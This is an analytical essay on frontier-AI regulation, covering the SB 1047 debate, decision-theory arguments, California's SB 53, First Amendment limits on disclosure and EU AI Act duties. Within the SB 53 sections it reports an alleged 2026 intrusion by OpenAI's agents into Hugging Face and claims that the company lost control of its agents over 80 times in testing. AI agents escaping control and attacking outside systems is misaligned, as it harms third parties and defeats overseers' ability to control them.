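Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, citing a tester who had seen models go from useless to "quite good" at biological weapons tasks within a year, and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named such weapons as a potential threat. This was evidence of capability, whereas Lofgren had asked for evidence of harm, so both could be right about the facts. They disagreed about whether a legislature may act on evidence of capability before it has evidence of harm.

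Wiener's arguments about the bill's contents were stronger. Lofgren had written that it would force companies to follow federal guidance that did not exist. The final text required them only to "consider" applicable guidance, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published a detailed draft that July. Wiener also pointed out that the legislature was considering about 30 other AI bills, including several on deepfakes and discrimination, so SB 1047 did not have to cover those harms.

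After the bill was amended in August, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo (2024) raised a better objection, that it might not work. They argued that officials could prevent biological attacks more effectively by controlling the physical tools needed to make a weapon, and that restricting openly published models in California would achieve little if people elsewhere could post modified versions online. Wiener had stressed that the duties applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. That addresses the concern that companies would escape the duties by moving, but not the problem of anonymous copies.

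Academics were also divided. In a commentary for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of a model and that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required developers to take reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms and did not require them to predict every use. CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed the bill, reported that researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had signed a statement against it. The researchers objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and expected the bill to discourage the release of open models.

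Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the bill. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they described it as the "bare minimum." They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but considered them probable enough to justify testing. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This last argument is poor, because a company pays for tests and audits whether or not the danger is real.

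Signatories of the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* told Newsom that they had different views on the bill and the risks but all wanted him to sign it. A simple calculation shows how people who disagree about a risk can support the same law.

### When the probability matters

To estimate what a set of duties is worth in a year, multiply the annual probability of the harm (*p*) by its cost (*H*) and by the fraction of the probability that the duties remove (*r*). The duties break even when this product equals their own annual cost (*C*):

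*p* × *r* × *H* = *C*, so *p* = *C* / (*r* × *H*)

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration and are not estimates for SB 1047.

| Annual cost of the duties | Cost of the harm | Cut in its probability | Break-even annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 billion | A tenth | 1% |
| $100 million | $1 trillion | A tenth | 0.1% |
| $100 million | $100 billion | A hundredth | 10% |
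| $10 billion | $1 trillion | A tenth | 10% |

Disagreement about probability matters only when the break-even point lies between the estimates. In the first row, legislators who put the annual probability at 2 percent and 20 percent should both vote for the duties. Two others who put it at 0.2 percent and 5 percent should vote differently, because the break-even point falls between their estimates. If the harm were $1 trillion, they should both vote for the duties too.

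The 2025 Delphi study counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its estimates can be compared roughly with the first row. Its average estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5 percent by 2030, is about 5 percent a year, well above the break-even point. The superforecasters' 2.13 percent by 2100 is only about 0.03 percent a year if spread evenly, but it refers to at least 800 million deaths. Even at $1 million per life, much less than US agencies normally assume, that is a loss of $800 trillion, which lowers the break-even probability to about one in 800,000 a year. The superforecasters' figure is some 200 times higher, so on these assumptions even the skeptics should accept the duties.

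That result is too easy to reach, because it depends on assuming that the duties cut the risk by a tenth. The possible loss is so large that duties removing one part in 2,000 of the risk would still be worth their cost, as would almost any other policy that helps slightly. Wright's formula in the lead case has the same flaw. The calculation shifts the dispute from how likely a catastrophe is to whether the duties make it any less likely. If Newsom was right that the bill would create a false sense of security, the duties could leave the risk unchanged or increase it, and no probability of catastrophe would then justify their cost.

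Opponents can also object that $100 million leaves out the largest cost, the value of models that companies delay or never release. The last row of the table allows for that by raising the cost a hundredfold. Supporters replied that compliance would be cheap because the largest developers had already promised similar testing, first to the White House and then at a summit in Seoul. But if companies would run the tests anyway, the law adds little safety, except when a company would otherwise break its promise.

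After the 2026 intrusions, a very low estimate of the probability of a damaging cyberattack is harder to defend than it was in 2024. No one has measured the cost or effect of SB 1047's duties, because the bill never became law.

### Avoiding the worst case

The calculation is of little use to someone who trusts no probability estimate. Such a person can instead use maximin, a rule from decision theory, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, applied the rule to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), an essay for the legal site Lawfare. He argued that when a technology carries a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, regulation that reduces the risk is better than waiting for probability estimates. He called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

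Applying maximin to every choice would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a street if they considered only the worst outcome, which is death. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, limited it to cases that meet three conditions. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces other options with outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcome must be realistic, not merely imagined. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a bad general rule for regulators, but finds it attractive when they can't assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic. He warns that the case for it weakens if avoiding the danger would impose very high costs or give up very large benefits.

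SB 1047 meets some of these conditions better than others. Mass casualties are clearly unacceptable, and the bill named specific ways AI could cause them. How much society gives up by choosing caution depends on the duty. Writing a protocol is a small burden compared with the benefits AI might bring, while a ban on training would sacrifice benefits most people care about a great deal. Maximin therefore supports SB 1047 more than a moratorium, if the bill's supporters were right that its duties were light.

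Tokson's use of the missing probabilities is less convincing. To show that the risk is not trivial, he cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. He also suggests estimating the risk by multiplying the chances that someone builds superhuman AI, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us, using precedents for each step. If each chance is between 10 and 50 percent, the product is between 0.1 and 12.5 percent, so dividing the problem into steps does not make the estimate much more precise. If such estimates are good enough to show that a risk is serious, they are also good enough to calculate expected costs, which makes maximin unnecessary.

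Another objection is that regulation has worst cases too. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that the bill would push developers toward secrecy, entrench the largest companies and endanger the US lead over China. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI could use maximin to oppose the bill. The usual answer is that an annual audit could lead to such an outcome only through a long and doubtful chain of events, whereas the chain from an untested model to a serious attack is shorter. Bengio's 2024 commentary *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* also points out that, unlike a bad law, which a legislature can repeal, an openly released model cannot be recalled once the public has downloaded it. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on judgments about likelihood, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

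The rule does not favor SB 1047 if it is applied strictly. A developer could follow every provision and still release a model that killed millions, so the worst outcome is a catastrophe with or without the law, and the law adds burdens of its own. Tokson avoids this result by asking whether regulation *reduces* the risk, which is a question about probability. His argument is better read as a claim that legislators should give extra weight to catastrophes when their estimates are poor. That is a sensible attitude to risk, but legislators would still need some reason to think the duties will help.

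The 2026 intrusions make a severe cyberattack more realistic, which Gardiner requires for applying maximin. But they also give analysts incidents and test results to estimate its probability from, so there is less need for the rule. An AI takeover remains the clearer candidate for maximin, if it counts as realistic.

### The presumption of liberty

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of good probabilities. In a 2024 essay that Tokson quotes, they start from the principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. They argue that there is neither a record of similar events nor an adequate theory for human extinction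 by AI, so a forecast of it is only its author's judgment. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes, they call estimating such a probability "not meaningful."

Tokson replies that their principle would invalidate a large part of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, although he admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater. The principle also leaves unclear whose freedom counts. A developer who releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk without asking them, and reasonable people can reject the belief that it is safe as well as the belief that it is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a presumption should settle ties in favor of leaving people alone. That answer is more persuasive when a company's conduct mainly affects itself and its customers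 than when a failure could kill strangers.

Lost innovation is another reason for the presumption. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that the precautionary principle can distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. It recommends rules for specific applications over general ones. Lost benefits are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patient whom a delayed discovery would have saved. But they are as speculative as the catastrophes, so anyone who rejects uncertain forecasts of harm should be equally wary of uncertain forecasts of lost benefits. AEI's main example of precaution is drug approval. SB 1047 required much less, so the objection is weaker against it than against licensing.

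*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written in February 2025, answers the demand for evidence by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, restrict what a company may do, while process rules, such as a nutrition label requirement, make it document and disclose information. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because companies have little incentive to publish what might embarrass them. The same distinction supports a threshold based on computing power. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, but if crossing the threshold only triggers paperwork, a company covered by mistake loses some time.

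*Pitfalls* also compares calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for delay. This argument is weaker because researchers had extensive data on deaths among smokers by the 1960s, and they have nothing similar for catastrophic AI harm. The comparison also leaves out cases in which people asked for more evidence and the feared harm never came.

Most of SB 1047 consisted of process rules. The protocol, test records, audits and incident reports would all have produced information, and the presumption of liberty counts only weakly against requiring them. The ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" was a substantive rule. It would have required a court to judge a danger that the experts could not measure, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are strongest there. Lofgren and Eshoo made a roughly similar distinction, opposing the bill as a whole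 but welcoming its whistleblower protections and the public reporting added by the August amendments. California also made a similar distinction in 2025 with SB 53, a successor law built around publishing and reporting.

Since the veto, it has become harder to reasonably deny that models can do serious things nobody asked them to do, though it is still reasonable to reject a forecast of extinction. Surveys since 2024 have added more opinions, but not the record of similar events that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. No publicly known incident has come close to a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it.

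## California's SB 53: duties to publish and report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned the kind of study he had said was missing. He convened a group of academics in late 2024, according to Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final report on June 17.

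In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from earlier technologies and industries, including the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels, and proposed principles for legislators. They did not forecast AI capabilities or estimate the probability of catastrophe. According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), the principles favor transparency, reporting of harmful events, and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes.

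Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January. The month after the report appeared, he rewrote the bill to follow it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What the law requires

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures model weights, and how it handles risks from models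 it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report certain serious incidents. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow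 and keep the full text for five years.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The smallest developer subject to these penalties would pay at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue per violation.

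A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concludes that this makes the commitments in a framework legally binding. The company still decides what to commit to, which is the main difference from SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required, with records that let others repeat the tests | As the company's own framework provides |
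| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Compliance with the company's own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though the framework must describe the use of third parties |
| State access to the full safety plan | On the attorney general's request | No general right of access |
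| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees.

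The legislature justified these duties mainly on the public-interest ground. In its findings, it mentioned concern that advanced models "could have" catastrophic capabilities, but it put more weight on the public's need for reliable information. Major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough for the public to rely on their reports.

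### The first year

Official evidence on compliance is scarce. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its annual summaries of incidents until January 2027, and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. A month after the law took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

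The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the most detailed allegation in September 2026, when it accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year. OpenAI's framework, published in May, promised to rate every new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune article. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under a different internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate assessment for loss of control.

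Whoever is right, outsiders could find the apparent gap by comparing two sets of public documents. Leaving out a promised rating may now break the law, whereas before 2026 it would have been at most a broken promise. But OpenAI could be accused of leaving out the ratings only because it had promised them. A company with a vaguer framework would have been less exposed to this accusation, so the law gives developers a reason to promise little.

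SB 53 has also failed to give the state a full account of what happens inside companies. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

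The attorney general sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November under unfair-competition and nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details and answered subpoenas mostly with material it had already published. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These are claims in a lawsuit, but they show that the state still needed subpoenas to ask how often a developer loses control of its models.

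### What a report is worth

The best argument for a duty to inform is that both sides of a dispute about a risk can gain from learning more about it. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and they measure it by how much learning something before a decision reduces a person's expected loss.

Suppose a hazard will cause a loss of 1,000 if it is real and nobody guards against it, and safeguards that remove it completely cost 150. A worried person who puts the chance at 10 percent expects to lose 100 by doing nothing, which is less than 150, so they do without the safeguards. With a perfect report, they would know in advance whether the hazard is real and would pay for safeguards only in the one case in ten where they are needed. That lowers their expected loss from 100 to 15, so the report is worth 85 to them.

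A skeptic who puts the chance at 1 percent expects to lose 10 without the report and 1.5 with it, so the report is worth 8.5. Both people should accept a report that costs less than 8.5, even though one thinks the hazard is ten times as likely as the other does. The table extends the example to other beliefs.

| Believed chance that the hazard is real | Expected loss without the report | Expected loss with a perfect report | Value of the report |
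|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 99% | 150 | 148.5 | 1.5 |

Someone who puts the chance above 15 percent would buy the safeguards even without a report, so the report helps by showing when they are unnecessary. That could appeal to developers, since a good report can free them from precautions as well as justify new ones. The report is worth little to people who are nearly certain either way. Someone who puts the chance at 99 percent, for example, wants safeguards now and may regard a reporting law as a waste of time.

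The common ground shrinks quickly once reports are imperfect. Suppose a report detects 60 percent of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of cases without one. For the worried person, an alarm raises the estimated chance of a hazard from 10 to 40 percent, easily enough to justify safeguards. Allowing for missed hazards and false alarms, their expected loss falls from 100 to 62.5, so the report is still worth 37.5.

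For the skeptic, the same alarm raises the chance from 1 percent to just under 6 percent. Safeguards are worthwhile only above 15 percent, so the skeptic would ignore the alarm, and the report would be worth nothing because it could not change the decision. A better test could restore some agreement. If the false alarm rate fell to 2 percent, an alarm would raise the skeptic's estimate to about 23 percent, and the report would be worth about 2. The argument therefore supports a law that produces accurate reports much more strongly than one that just produces many.

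SB 53 does little to ensure that developers' reports are accurate. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and, largely, its own tests. If a company picks tests that its model is bound to pass, its report will be reassuring whether or not the model is dangerous, so a careful reader should learn almost nothing from it. A less careful reader may be reassured anyway, and then the report does harm. The ban on misleading statements prevents some of this, but it still allows a company to use an easy test and describe it honestly.

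Information also has no value if nobody can act on it. SB 53 does not authorize any official to demand safeguards or delay a release because a report is alarming. In the example, this is like removing the option to spend 150. The developer may still fix the problem, customers may go elsewhere, and legislators may pass another law. But the developer would pay for the safeguards while other people would suffer much of the harm, so it has less incentive to act than the example assumes.

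These weaknesses matter less if the reports take little work to produce. A developer can satisfy the transparency duty with a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, so even a modest gain in knowledge could justify requiring them. An expensive testing program would be harder to justify on information alone, unless it included independent testers or a power to act on the results.

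### Who produces the evidence

Researchers agree more about collecting evidence than about what to do before they have it. Bommasani and colleagues want AI policy to rest on empirical research, but they accept modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. By that standard, tests of dangerous capabilities count as evidence, so Lofgren's objection to SB 1047 would not have been decisive.

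In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and colleagues are more suspicious of how people use the phrase "evidence-based". They worry about who produces the evidence as well as how much there is. AI companies decide what outsiders can examine and which results to publish, and they fund or employ many of the researchers. Familiar, easily measured harms get more attention than unprecedented ones. A legislature that waits for this process to supply proof lets the industry it may regulate influence when it acts.

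Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to seek evidence actively, and list 15 kinds of rule that would help. SB 53 includes several of them, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but omits others, including government registration of models and independent risk assessments.

The two groups agree more than their titles suggest, because Bommasani and colleagues also recommend disclosure and outside scrutiny. They named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into SB 53's findings almost word for word but left out third-party evaluations. That omission is hard to defend on either view, because if evidence should guide policy, it matters whether someone other than the developer can check it.

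In September 2026 Newsom signed laws that begin to fill the gap by creating a framework for outside audits and a state registry of AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said the state could not let industry "grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Disagreement remains over substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Bommasani and colleagues favor targeted measures that balance benefits against material risks, which can mean waiting for more evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting has drawbacks too and that the evidence is likely to be skewed. Their position has a weakness, because almost any rule yields some information, and a license application yields a great deal. If producing evidence were enough to justify a measure, the distinction between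 labeling a product and banning it would matter little. The burden a measure imposes still has to be in proportion to the information it produces.

Neither side gives a threshold for tightening the duties as reports accumulate, or for ending them after years of harmless reports. SB 53 sets none either. Under SB 53, a state department recommends updated definitions every year, but the law has no expiry date and does not require anyone to review whether its duties are still worthwhile.

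### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and companies can invoke it. A law that requires a company to disclose information may therefore be unconstitutional even if the information is valuable.

Courts are most lenient toward laws that require advertisers to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose the possible court costs. A government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

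Outside that category, a disclosure law usually faces a harder test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the lenient category. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this requirement was probably unconstitutional, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own and abortion was a controversial subject. A separate rule required unlicensed centers to disclose that they were unlicensed. It failed even under *Zauderer*, because the state had not shown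 that it addressed more than a hypothetical harm. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the ruling did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings.

This brings the dispute about AI risk back into court. A judge who would defer to the legislature on the science under *Jacobson* might still ask for evidence of a real problem before letting the state compel speech. California can cite the 2026 intrusions as evidence of loss of control in testing. It has less evidence for the larger catastrophes that SB 53 mentions.

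Two appeals rulings suggest what governments can make companies disclose about a disputed hazard. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed Berkeley to require phone sellers to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure, although the danger from phones was contested. In 2023 the court rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most health agencies had not found that it causes cancer and the warning would have made sellers take one side. SB 53 is closer to the phone notice because it requires a developer to describe its tests and their results, but not to say that its model is dangerous.

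*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a greater threat to the frameworks. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to reveal their opinions on politically contested subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the companies could define the categories however they liked, or not define them at all. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

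SB 53 likewise requires a company to define its own categories and explain how it handles them. A developer that considers catastrophic risk a fantasy could argue that the law forces it to discuss a contested idea as if it were serious. California's best answer is that a framework covers how the company engineers its own product, a subject further from political opinion than a policy on hate speech. That defense is strongest for release dates and test results, and weaker for a company's judgment about whether a risk is acceptable.

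A lawsuit now before the Ninth Circuit could affect all these duties. Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI and now SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates its right to free speech, is too vague, and destroys trade secrets, which it calls "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The trial court refused to block the law, and the company appealed.

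Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the effect on other laws will depend mostly on which test the judges choose. The trial court used intermediate scrutiny. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and several outside groups want a more lenient standard. California says consumers need accurate information to decide what to buy. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to an ingredient label. Rashkovich is a lawyer at one of the groups that filed a brief against SpaceXAI. The comparison suits a list of datasets better than SB 53's frameworks, which also contain a developer's assessments of risk.

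A broad ruling for SpaceXAI would therefore endanger SB 53's publishing duties, while a ruling for California might protect only factual disclosures. The whistleblower protections would probably survive either ruling, because they don't require the company to publish its views on risk. SB 53 also keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

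## The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

SB 53 lets each developer decide how to test its models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, makes testing compulsory for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act also requires providers, the companies that put these models on the EU market, to reduce the risks they find and to secure the models. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. The duties apply even if nobody has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

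### A market law with a safety purpose

The EU has no general power to legislate for public safety. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national laws to improve how its internal market works. Article 1 of the Act, which ETO AGORA reproduces, therefore first states the aim of improving the internal market. It then adds the aims of ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation.

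Under this legal basis, the legislature needed good reason to expect that member states would otherwise pass conflicting AI laws. That expectation is much easier to support than a forecast of catastrophe. The requirement still limits what the EU can pass. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing for trade. But a law that does help the market may also pursue safety.

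Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, relied on the public-interest ground when enforcement began, saying the Act gives innovators legal certainty "while protecting the public interest," according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. She doesn't seem convinced by the worst forecasts. In an October interview with European news agencies, she said industry warnings about human extinction could be part of companies' marketing, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

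### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples ranging from making biological weapons easier to develop to large-scale disinformation. The category is therefore much broader than catastrophic risk in the Californian laws.

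In practice, a model falls under the duties because of its capabilities, and nobody has to measure its risk first. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. In 2024, it explained only that the most advanced models "may pose" systemic risks because they push the state of the art.

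The threshold quickly became outdated. Independent estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above 10^25 operations, and newer models are far more capable. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text still contained the original figure as of late July 2026.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example,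 a company might submit test results showing that an expensive training run had produced a mediocre model. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated," the Commission rejects them and the duties apply.

The provider thus has to prove the absence of risk, as in the strong form of the precautionary principle. Unlike OSHA in the benzene case, the Commission has clear authority to require this, because the legislature itself shifted the burden of proof. The consequence of failing to meet that burden is also milder, because the provider may still sell the model but has to test and secure it.

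### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Separately, they must report serious incidents.

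The security duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Arab48's Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers who release a model under an open license still have all of these duties.

Article 55 leaves a lot undefined, including which tests count as state of the art. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on July 10, 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter promises to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. It also promises to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find qualified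 evaluators.

Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and a recital in the Act's preamble allows for internal testing. But Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Act requires external testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That claim is accurate for companies that promised external testing by signing the Code, but a company that did not sign could reasonably argue that good internal tests satisfy Article 55.

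The Code is a voluntary way to comply with mandatory duties, and a company that refuses to sign it has to demonstrate compliance another way. When the duties began to apply, the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code.

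Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The promise to use outside evaluators gives some support to his claim that the Code exceeds the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules as overreach, so its refusal to sign the rest was not about safety testing.

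Under the Code, companies still make many of the important decisions. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers partly decide what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. SB 53 has a similar weakness, but the AI Office has more power to address the Code's because it can demand documents and run its own tests.

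### What the Commission needs before it intervenes

The standing duties apply on the basis of a model's capabilities or training compute, without further evidence about that model. The Commission's powers to intervene have separate conditions, which are mostly stricter for harsher measures.

| Step | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is "necessary" to assess compliance |
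| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" |
| Evaluation by the AI Office (Article 92) | Information is "insufficient," or the Office wants to "investigate systemic risks" |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

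The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The European Commission's *Article 90* also lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and requires it to give facts and reasons for every alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model without an alert if the company's answers are insufficient to judge compliance.

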